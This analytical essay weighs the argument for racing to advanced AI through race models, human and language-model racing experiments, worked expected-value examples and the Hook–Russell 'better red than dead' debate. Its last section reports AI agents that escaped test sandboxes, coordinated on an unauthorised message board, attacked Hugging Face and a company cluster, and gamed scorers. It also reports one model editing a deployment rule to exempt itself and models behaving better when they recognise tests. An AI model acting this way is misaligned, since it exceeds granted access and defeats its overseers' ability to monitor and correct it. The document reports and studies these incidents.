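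Other recent models let rivals respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms repeatedly choose a speed between a complete pause and a flat-out race. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of a safety threshold that rises over time, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which racing can continue forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high, the opposite of what Tan's cancellation would suggest. Hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace, so secrecy is harmful when firms are trying to cooperate, although it protected the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.

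Safety research alone may not end such a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that if the danger grows in proportion to the distance above the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a lead raises a country's chance of winning but does not guarantee it, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85. If that means an 85 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, as it would in the older model, then when *W* is below 0.15 no country gains by racing against a rival that has paused, because a safe defeat is worth more than a risky victory. The answer changes if the loser gets nothing, so this model,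 like Tan's, depends heavily on premise 2, that being first matters greatly.

Even if Tan is right about a race already under way, a government in the suicide region would gain from a rule that stopped everyone. Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. The first is to require developers to deposit money before launching, which they would forfeit if they launched without an independent safety certificate. Removing the suicide region entirely would require a deposit of twice the disaster's cost to one country. Nobody could pay that if the disaster were global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second is to share the prize. In the example where the disaster costs 500, the follower would need about 48 per cent of the prize. Few governments would promise a rival that much, but a smaller share would still weaken the motive to rush.

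Tan expects inspections to calm the early stages of a race but cause a sprint near the end, when the country behind sees it is about to lose. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Anthropic's six-week postponement after the attack on Hugging Face is early evidence against this, but the delay was short, and no government has yet given up a lead because of a warning.

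### People in a simulated race

Models assume that competitors calculate. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Of these, 340 finished the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test on the rules.

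Each participant ran an imaginary company and raced against one other person. In every round, both simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted about nine rounds on average. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and the two companies split the points if they tied.

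Unsafe development also earned more in each round. Players got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

The drawback of choosing Unsafe was that players who won or tied risked losing everything at the end. Those who chose Unsafe every time faced a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and those who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

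Under these rules, a little unsafe development could greatly raise a player's expected score. In a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it, even in the 90 per cent group. The player could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe and tying.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's taste for gambling would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and it had a much larger share of South Africans than the 60 per cent group,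 so the difference between those two groups may not be due to risk alone.

In the main result, players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute this to a fear of falling behind, since Unsafe, at 1.5 steps a round, offers a chance to catch up. The effect is modest and depends on the previous round's choices. In their most detailed analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant at the usual statistical threshold, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

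A clearer pattern was that players copied each other. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that one country racing makes its rival race too. But the researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. They also warn that the associations may not be causal, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the game.

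If the falling-behind effect is real and applies to countries, a larger American lead could make Chinese developers take more risks even as it let American ones take fewer. The theory also suggests this. In the first example above, when the leader's safety is 0.5, the follower is willing to accept safety as low as 0.2. This does no harm in the model because only the winner's AI matters, but a Chinese laboratory that came second would still have an AI and could use it.

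A game like this cannot show how a government would behave. The players were mostly young people competing with strangers for a few pounds. They could not negotiate or sign a treaty, and their screens showed exactly how much risk they had built up, which AI developers cannot know. More importantly, the setback could not affect the loser. Players therefore had the ordinary reason to wait that Tan thinks a race to AGI would remove, so the game cannot test what people do when a disaster would hit both sides.

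### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models' choices in the two-player game with those of the human participants. Each model raced against copies of itself, and the comparison used 60 players per model and 340 people. The table shows how often the models and people chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Players | Share of Unsafe choices |
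|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

People varied far more than any one model did. A computer analysis sorted the players' sequences of choices into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the humans, but only two occurred among the Claude Opus 5 players. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the humans, but it did not respond to its opponent's choices as people did.

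The effect of falling behind varied with the model and its instructions. In separate races among three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. GPT-5.4-nano's figures were almost equal, at 84 and 87 per cent. When the instructions described the company's boss as keen on risk, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last.

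Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is an artefact, because a player who often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so tends to end up in front. The same problem could hide the effect of falling behind in the human game, where winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers. Separating the two explanations would require randomly assigning players to first or last place.

The wording of the instructions affected the models' choices much more than position in the race did. Moving from the most cautious description of the boss to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model tested in addition to the group of seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the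 time. Its choices might look strategic without being based on any calculation of what it stood to gain.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how governments or companies would race. It is stronger evidence against using language models to predict a race, because changing the instructions could produce almost any answer.

### Racing or slowing: a worked example

These models and games cannot determine whether a government should race, but an example with invented figures shows what the government would need to know. Suppose a country that races has a 90 per cent chance of being first and, if it is first, a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If it slows down, those chances fall to 70 and 10 per cent. A rival that is first has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. Rendall and colleagues think that officials could come to tolerate even a double-digit risk like this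 if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

| Outcome | Chance if the country races | Chance if it slows |
|---|---|---|
| It is first and keeps control | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% |
| The rival is first and keeps control | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% |
| Someone loses control | 20% | 13% |

Now score the outcomes. The country's own controlled AI is worth 1, loss of control is worth 0 whoever built the AI, and the rival's controlled AI is worth *r*. This *r* is the same as 1 − *e* in *Racing to the Precipice*. Racing then scores 0.72 + 0.08*r* and slowing scores 0.63 + 0.24*r*. Racing is better if

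0.72 + 0.08*r* > 0.63 + 0.24*r*,

which means that 0.09 is greater than 0.16*r*, or that *r* is below about 0.56. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be only a quarter as good as its own should race on these figures. One that thinks it would be three-quarters as good should slow down, even though both governments agree about every probability.

The strong form of the argument requires *r* to be below 0, because it ranks the rival's controlled AI below an uncontrolled one. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other this much, with an enmity above 1, but leave them out of their model. A government can favour racing even if it puts *r* above 0. At 0.3, for example, it would race on the figures above but would still rather see the rival win than lose control of its own AI.

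The answer depends on how bad the rival's victory would be, how likely each course is to end in loss of control, and how much slowing down would reduce the chance of being first. The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Changed assumption | Racing is better if *r* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Slowing leaves an 80% chance of being first | 0 |
| Slowing cuts the risk of losing control only to 18% | 0.91 |
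| Racing carries a 30% risk of losing control | 0 |
| Racing carries a 40% risk of losing control | −0.56 |

If slowing down leaves an 80 per cent chance of being first, rather than 70 per cent, it is the better choice for every *r* above 0. The case for racing is reasonable at 70 per cent, but at 80 per cent only a supporter of the strong form could accept it.

The last two rows are a problem for the middle form, which is about an AI already known to disobey. If the disobedience is a sign that racing carries a 30 per cent risk of losing control, racing is better only for someone who would prefer no control at all to a rival's control. At 40 per cent, even a moderate preference of that kind isn't enough to make racing better. A defender of the middle form has to show either that this kind of disobedience leaves the risk well below these levels or that slowing down would do little to reduce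 it, as in the third row.

The result also depends on how risky the government thinks its rival is. If it thought the rival had a 60 per cent chance of losing control, racing would be better for every *r* up to 1, because a rival's victory would probably end in disaster. This is Tan's saviour premium again, and a government that wants to race would be tempted to overestimate that premium.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the rival continues at full speed. If the rival slowed down as much as the country did, the country might keep its 90 per cent chance of being first while both sides' risk of losing control fell to 10 per cent. The country's score would then be 0.81 + 0.09*r*, higher than the score for racing at any value of *r* in the table.

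## Is a rival's victory worse than losing control of AI?

The strong form of the multipolar trap argument assumes that an AI controlled by a rival would be worse than one that nobody controls (*r* below 0 in the worked example above). This is a judgement about how good or bad two possible futures would be, so no model can settle it. People who make this judgement usually know what they fear about a rival's victory but say much less about what losing control would be like.

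### What would China have won?

"A Chinese victory" could mean that China uses AI to overthrow other governments and rule the world. It could also mean that China becomes so rich and admired that other countries copy its institutions, or only that its own government becomes impossible to overthrow. Only the first could plausibly be worse than losing control of AI. If China merely gained influence, Americans would still live under their own laws and could try to win it back.

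China's past behaviour is weak evidence about which it would choose. It has only one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, and since 1949 it has fought its wars in or against neighbouring countries. But it also claims Taiwan, and for most of that time it couldn't have fought far from home. The United States had a small army in 1895 and had barely expanded beyond its own continent, yet it took the Philippines from Spain in 1898.

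Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that countries rarely win a technology race in the sense the argument needs. No country won a race for electricity or the car, and every developed country now has both. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals still had planes that were only slightly less stealthy. Nuclear weapons were different because there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. Alexander thinks AI will resemble the bombers unless it suddenly starts improving itself very quickly. If he is right, a Chinese lead would be a setback for the United States, and *r* would be closer to 1 than to 0.

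The strong form therefore has to be about the extreme case, in which China has an obedient superintelligence and no other country can resist it.

### Rule without end

Dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to fire, officials changed sides or foreign governments helped the rebels. A superintelligence could protect a ruler from all of these dangers. Amodei has argued that today's autocracies are limited because they need people to carry out orders, and there are limits to what people will do to their neighbours. He argues that AI would remove this constraint.

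The American philosopher Sidney Hook made a similar argument during the Cold War. Some people hoped that if the Soviet Union won, a resistance movement might eventually liberate the conquered West. Hook (1962) replied that a communist dictatorship sets up its own underground to catch the real one. If it also had the world's only nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered the rebels.

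How bad the dictatorship would be depends greatly on how long it lasts. If a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, it has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.01 per cent, the regime would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century and would last 10,000 years on average.

A regime that lasted so long would also keep its mistakes. Hook admitted that the Western democracies contained many injustices, but he thought people could remove them as long as they could freely give or refuse their consent. Nobody could remove injustices under a government that had no reason to listen to its people. If its leaders were wrong about how to treat animals, or about whether some computer programs can suffer, the error might continue for thousands of years.

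### Would people flourish under it?

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) tries to work out what life would be like under Chinese Communist Party (CCP) dominance, which the party's critics often don't do. OscarD isn't American, and wrote the essay partly to check whether preferring an American lead was just a personal bias. OscarD judges futures mainly by the welfare of everyone who would live in them, and warns that a CCP-dominated future looks considerably worse to someone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

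By that standard, several objections to the CCP become weaker. OscarD thinks minorities would make up a small part of a future population of trillions, because the government would have assimilated them, brutally if necessary, or left them out when it settled space. Leaders who could stop any rebellion with tiny drones might not bother to police what people said. A superintelligence might plan an economy well enough to avoid a disaster like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in famine.

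OscarD tentatively concludes that the average person's welfare would be "fairly high", but expects such a future to miss most of what it could have achieved. Over recent centuries, people have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and OscarD's impression is that most of these changes began in the West. A society in which one or a few leaders hold all the power would be worse at adopting strange new ideas, and the best moral ideas may well seem strange now. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is far more liberal, so OscarD blames the system of government rather than Chinese values.

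The essay ends by supporting an American lead, but it does not support the strong form. OscarD never claims that a pretty good future, even one far short of the best, would be worse than a future in which nobody controls the AI. OscarD wants the United States ahead partly because a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, which would leave less time for alignment and make loss of control more likely.

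Alexander is more optimistic about the rulers. He says Xi put Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in camps because he feared they would revolt. If Xi owned a superintelligence, nobody could revolt against him, so he would have no reason for camps. Abundance would also remove most disputes about who gets what, and Alexander would be content to let China's National People's Congress, the US constitution or Meta's corporate charter settle the rest, such as who gets the nearest star systems. He doesn't think the choice among them matters enough to justify reducing humanity's chance of survival.

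Fear of revolt explains some repression but not all of it. Even if nobody threatens to rebel, a government may suppress a religion because it thinks the religion is false, or want everyone to speak one language. Leaders also fear one another, and a superintelligence that ends the danger of revolt would make it more tempting to seize the leadership. OscarD points out that authoritarian governments have rarely become less repressive even when they were secure.

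Alexander makes an exception for a ruler who enjoys hurting people. He thinks Xi is not one, but a permanent regime would have many rulers after Xi. In the discussion under OscarD's essay, researchers described their cross-cultural survey of more than 1,000 people, which asked about creating a system that would make deserving people suffer unbearable pain forever. Between 16 and 19 per cent of the Chinese respondents consistently endorsed ideas like this, as did 10 to 14 per cent of the Americans. Online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable, but if the result is even roughly right, there is a small chance of appalling cruelty under either country's rule. Someone could reasonably think that a future of endless torture would be worse than human extinction.

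### An American superintelligence

An American victory would not necessarily leave ordinary Americans in charge, as Katzke and Futerman warned. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked what life under each country's AI would be like for a citizen of neither, and said it was not obvious which to cheer for.

Erich Grunewald replied that the United States has a free press, independent courts and voters with some influence over the government, so the world would be more likely to hear about an accident or a reckless decision at an American laboratory. He contrasted this with the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. Another commenter, sanyer, thought that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and that this would destroy the checks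 that make the country a democracy.

Both may be right, because they are talking about different times. A journalist or a judge can influence how a company builds a superintelligence, but may be powerless once somebody controls it. A third commenter thought the best argument for the United States was that a more ethical president would soon replace Trump. But that would help only if whoever was president when superintelligence arrived agreed to leave office.

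The American system still gives people more chances to prevent a seizure of power, but the risk of one reduces the advantage of an American victory over a Chinese victory. Suppose, using invented scores, that a free American-led future is worth 100, an American dictatorship 40 and a Chinese dictatorship 30. If an American victory had a 25 per cent chance of ending in dictatorship, it would be worth 85 on average. It would still be much better than a Chinese victory, but by 55 points instead of 70.

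### What losing control could mean

Loss of control covers a wider range of futures than Chinese rule does. In the worst, AI kills everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In a less extreme future, AI systems run the economy and the armies, and people live on whatever the systems have no use for. In the mildest, AI looks after people generously but ignores their requests to do something differently.

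At the mild end, losing control of AI would be much like living under a comfortable dictatorship. The main objection to permanent Chinese rule, that nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes, applies here too. But a Chinese government would at least be made up of human beings, who need air and food and usually care what happens to their children. An uncontrolled AI might have none of these needs or attachments.

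Losing control of AI could therefore lead to outcomes other than extinction, and comparing these with a rival's victory gives the strong form of the argument its best defence. Suppose a free American-led future is worth 100, a future in which humans survive but have no power is worth 40, and extinction is worth 0. The table shows the average value of losing control for different chances of extinction.

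| Chance that losing control leads to extinction | Average value of losing control |
|---|---|
| 25% | 30 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 75% | 10 |
| 95% | 2 |

Someone who gives Chinese rule a score of 15 would prefer losing control of AI if they put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent, but not if they put it at 75 per cent. Someone who gives Chinese rule 45 would never prefer losing control, because even the powerless survivors would be worse off than China's subjects. So a person can consistently hold the strong form without believing that life under the CCP would be worse than death.

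However, it is hard to justify scoring powerless survival high and Chinese rule low. If powerlessness is what makes Chinese rule terrible, it should make an uncontrolled AI terrible too. The difference in scores has to come from how the two would treat people, and there is much more evidence about this for the CCP than for an uncontrolled superintelligence. Most people in China today live ordinary lives, with families, jobs and holidays, but nobody knows whether people would have any of these under an AI that ignored their wishes.

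A person could also give an uncontrolled AI a better score because they value the AI's own future, as Sutton's talk about succession might suggest. But then the score would have to include the AI's experiences, if it has any, and whether its goals are worth pursuing.

### Better red than dead?

During the Cold War, people argued over a similar choice between communist rule and nuclear war, with the slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red". Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, wrote in a note catalogued as the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 77838* (2004) that he had a "sharp controversy" with Sidney Hook in 1958. They disagreed about whether the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory.

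In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalls that Hook thought it would be better for the human race to cease to exist than for Russia to rule the world. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, which could be immensely better than the past as long as people survive. His example was the Mongol empire, where only a generation separated the horrible Genghis Khan from the admirable Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side. He based his case on hope and conceded that it was "not a logical argument", though he expected most people to find it convincing.

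In his *Open Letter to Eisenhower and Krushchev* (1957), which the New Statesman published, Russell told the American and Soviet leaders that their supreme concern must be to keep the human race in existence. He thought neither side could win a world war because it would exterminate both. He asked the leaders to meet, accept each other's existence and stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and did not recommend that either side surrender.

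In the symposium *The Cold War and the West* (1962), Hook described his position more mildly than Russell did. He wrote that it was "patently absurd" to think the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, since it was then doing neither. He also called it dogmatism to predict that a nuclear war would certainly end all life. But he refused to accept survival "at *any* moral cost". He argued that people on a sinking ship may not behave like beasts in the rush for the lifeboats, even if everyone aboard is likely to drown. He thought people who had died fighting Hitler could fairly ask why they had been expected to resist evils that others were now willing to live under.

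Russell was horrified to hear Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady, say in a BBC discussion that she would rather see the human race destroyed than have it succumb to communism. According to the essay *Civil Defense*, the diplomat George Kennan took the opposite view, that it was better to be red than dead. The essay added that the United States had so far avoided being either. Another contributor to the 1962 symposium rejected both slogans because he thought it was pointless to choose in advance while there were still ways to avoid the choice.

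### How far the comparison goes

The AI debate closely resembles Hook and Russell's in that they too were weighing a tyranny they could describe against a catastrophe nobody had seen. Both preferred a third course, which in AI might be an agreement with inspections or a slowdown that uses up part of the lead. A government that presents Chinese rule and uncontrolled AI as the only options, without first trying these alternatives, makes the mistake Hook complained about.

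But Hook's policy does not support the strong form, because it was a policy of deterrence. Hook believed that the Soviet leaders would never start a war unless they expected an easy victory, so a strong West would prevent one. The West threatened nuclear war in order to prevent it, and the policy succeeded only if nobody used the weapons. An uncontrolled AI is the disaster itself, and a government cannot hold it in reserve like a missile or call off the harm in return for its rival's good behaviour.

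The odds also differ. Suppose deterrence carried a 1 per cent chance of human extinction, and disarming would have brought a 50 per cent chance of Soviet rule. Someone could favour deterrence while believing extinction was 49 times as bad as Soviet rule. Hook's policy in 1962 therefore did not depend on the belief Russell attributed to him in 1958. In the strong form the disaster is certain, so anyone who accepts it must think the disaster less bad than a rival's victory.

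The threats of sabotage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum considered would be closer to deterrence, because they would depend on what the other side did and would require weapons that the country making them controlled. A government that refused to build an AI it could not control would still have its army, its nuclear weapons and the AI systems that obeyed it, so it would not be surrendering. It would be at China's mercy only if China had a superintelligence that could defeat all of these.

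But in that case the comparison also fails for Russell. His hope that a Kublai might follow a Genghis assumes that rulers die and regimes change. The Soviet Union collapsed 33 years after his dispute with Hook. A regime with an obedient superintelligence might never collapse, and its leaders might not die if AI extended their lives. Supporters of the strong form can fairly say that such a regime would have given Russell less reason for hope.

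A rival's victory would leave some reason for hope, because a ruler who controls a superintelligence can still change his mind, listen to its advice or choose a kinder successor. Nothing comparable can happen after extinction. If people survive an uncontrolled AI, the AI might treat them better later, but they would be relying on a mind they did not understand.

Hook also pointed out that Russell had once urged the West to use its atomic monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union. Russell may have changed his mind about communism, but his change of position also makes sense as a response to risk. When only one country had atomic bombs, threatening to use them could not have ended the human race, but by 1958 both sides had hydrogen bombs. Similarly, someone who now wants the United States to win the AI race could turn against racing if AI systems became harder to control, even if their opinion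 of China had not improved.

### Who may take the risk for others?

Hook said in a later interview, Reason's *Challenge from a Social Democrat*, that he was prepared to die, if necessary, for people's freedom to choose how they live. Few would deny him the right to risk his own life, but an uncontrolled AI could kill people who had never agreed to that risk. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so an American government that accepted the risk would be accepting it mostly for people in other countries, who cannot vote it out.

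Hook's examples of resistance don't settle this. He praised the Jews who fought in the Warsaw Ghetto, but they risked their own lives against a government that was already murdering them. China's victory might harm a farmer in Peru, but she is not already facing death, and nobody has asked her whether she would risk extinction to avoid the danger of Chinese rule.

Societies let drivers endanger pedestrians and chemical plants endanger nearby towns, partly because most people benefit from cars and chemicals, and because courts can make a careless driver or company pay. If an AI race caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The benefits of winning the race would also be less evenly shared, since an American victory would mean much more to an American official than to a Peruvian farmer.

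This affects which bets are acceptable. In the worked example above, racing was the better choice only if *r* was below 0.56. An American who puts *r* at 0.2 would race. For someone who puts it at 0.8 and lives in a country on good terms with both powers, a race would mean a higher chance of death over a contest whose result matters less to them. China's 1.4 billion people are in an even stranger position, because they already live under the CCP and could be killed by a race supposedly meant to save the world from its rule.

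The strongest objection is that holding back also imposes a risk on others. If China conquered Taiwan because the United States had slowed down, the Taiwanese would not have consented to that either. Hook similarly argued that pacifists share responsibility for evils that an intelligent use of force could have prevented. Many people in Japan and Taiwan might well put *r* as low as an American would, and a fair count has to include them.

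Every policy endangers people who have not agreed to it, so the choice cannot rest on consent alone. But a government that claims to be protecting the world should weigh the outcomes as people around the world would, rather than only as its own officials do. It also has a duty to look for policies that other countries would accept, and a limit on dangerous systems, verified by inspection, would probably win more support abroad than an uncontrolled AI.

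A Chinese official could reason the same way about the United States. He might believe that American rule would be permanent and humiliating, and conclude that an uncontrolled Chinese AI would be better. If both governments acted on the strong form of the argument, each would be willing to inflict on the whole world an outcome that almost everyone else wants to avoid. Anyone who thinks only their own country may take such a risk needs a reason that people in other countries could accept.

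### What each ranking requires

Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than losing control of AI has to believe that China would rule other countries rather than merely overtake them, that its rule would last, and that life under it would be worse than the average result of losing control. To believe the last of these, they have to think either that an uncontrolled AI would probably let people live tolerably well or that CCP rule would be so cruel that extinction would be preferable. OscarD and Alexander both give reasons to doubt such cruelty, although neither can rule it out.

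The opposite view, that losing control of AI would be worse, requires assuming less. Someone can hold it even if they believe that the CCP would rule the world forever, persecute minorities and prevent most moral progress. They need only believe that an uncontrolled AI would be quite likely to kill everyone, and that most people under CCP rule would have lives worth living.

A person who ranks the outcomes this way may still want the United States to race, as in the worked example. Whether they should think racing with a disobedient AI is worth the risk depends on how much its disobedience raises the chance of losing control.

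## Can misbehaviour be tolerated without losing control?

Under the middle form of the multipolar trap argument, a country may keep using an AI that disobeys, on the assumption that people will still be able to correct it. Several AI systems disobeyed their developers in 2026, and the details of those cases give some idea of when that assumption holds.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each of which required an AI agent to break into a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

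Agents that got stuck found ways to reach the internet and each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI discovered the activity after a security alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests.

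METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI puts more weight on ordinary cheating and calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver. But it agrees that worries about the scorer kept agents going for days after they had the answer.

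On either account, the agents were trying to get a good score and did not set out to harm anyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". This is more reassuring about the agents' aims than about their obedience. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. One held back until another agent posted a "go" without the authority to give it. Others refused and left the message board.

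METR's findings have limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

By the definition of loss of control used so far, OpenAI did not lose control, because it could still stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. But that power is of little use to a company that doesn't know it needs to act, and the message board had been running for more than ten days before OpenAI knew. An OpenAI team had also seen agents using an earlier board and reaching the internet in late May, and the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

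### Other unauthorised actions

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Someone had left a test environment connected to the open internet by mistake. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own on 28 July. It ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks and counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable public model, took the other two. Some agents tried to deceive real people outside the test.

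OpenAI notes that the agents had live internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't fully explain what happened.

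A defender of the middle form can point out that the test conditions were unusual. The tasks were extremely hard, the testers had switched off safeguards, and the rules were sometimes vague. Few customers will ask an office assistant to break into a network, but a military will ask its AI to do so, and an enemy's network may also be nearly impossible to enter.

### Fewer faults in one test, more in another

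OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first four rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests. The last row comes from AISI, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
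|---|---|---|
| Caused a misaligned outcome in a computer-use task | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or block at work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits decoy during a hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

In the computer-use test, models worked with realistic email, sales and project-management software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous to provoke mistakes, but every task had a safe solution. The largest improvement was in unauthorised transactions, which fell from 38.0 to 6.8 per cent when models ran without the extra instructions. Customers get the extra instructions by default, so the second row, which shows a smaller improvement, is closer to what they would experience.

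AISI's test gave the models difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no attack could reach a real system. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of its runs, while GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed one.

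Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. An assistant can become more careful with customers' money without becoming more careful during a hacking challenge. OpenAI trained Astra to pause before consequential actions at work and penalised cheating across many tasks. The result in the fourth row suggests that the training against cheating carried over to one kind of hacking task, but AISI's result suggests that it didn't carry over to another. OpenAI warns that its decoy test, which used only two decoys, provides limited evidence about other situations.

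Ability also matters, because a model can complete an attack only if it is both willing and skilled enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that an old model attempts an attack in 40 per cent of runs and succeeds in 15 per cent of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 6 per cent of runs. A new model that attempts attacks in only 30 per cent of runs but nearly always succeeds will complete almost five times as many. But skill probably doesn't fully explain Astra's results, since AISI found that it carried out several kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models did.

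Clearer instructions greatly reduced misbehaviour. In an earlier round of AISI's test, which OpenAI included in the system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly. This supports the view that much misbehaviour comes from careless instructions. But nobody can list every forbidden action in advance, and a user who has ruled something out expects it never to happen.

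Even if the rate of misbehaviour falls, the number of incidents can rise. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, a rule allowed only code from the main, reviewed version to go live, and Astra changed the rule to make an exception. Astra's rate, about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, was less than half of Sol's, but a company that used AI three times as much because the new model was so much better would still see more incidents.

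### Tests that the model recognises

A model that can tell when somebody is testing it may behave well only during tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, testers will see it misbehave 5 per cent of the time. If a later version recognises nine in ten, they will see it misbehave 1 per cent of the time. The model will appear to misbehave a fifth as often, although its behaviour in real work hasn't changed.

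In OpenAI's coding comparison, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. To check whether this explained why Astra received fewer serious flags, OpenAI left out every case in which either model had shown such awareness. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer. This is good evidence that the improvement was at least partly real, but the check could not exclude cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

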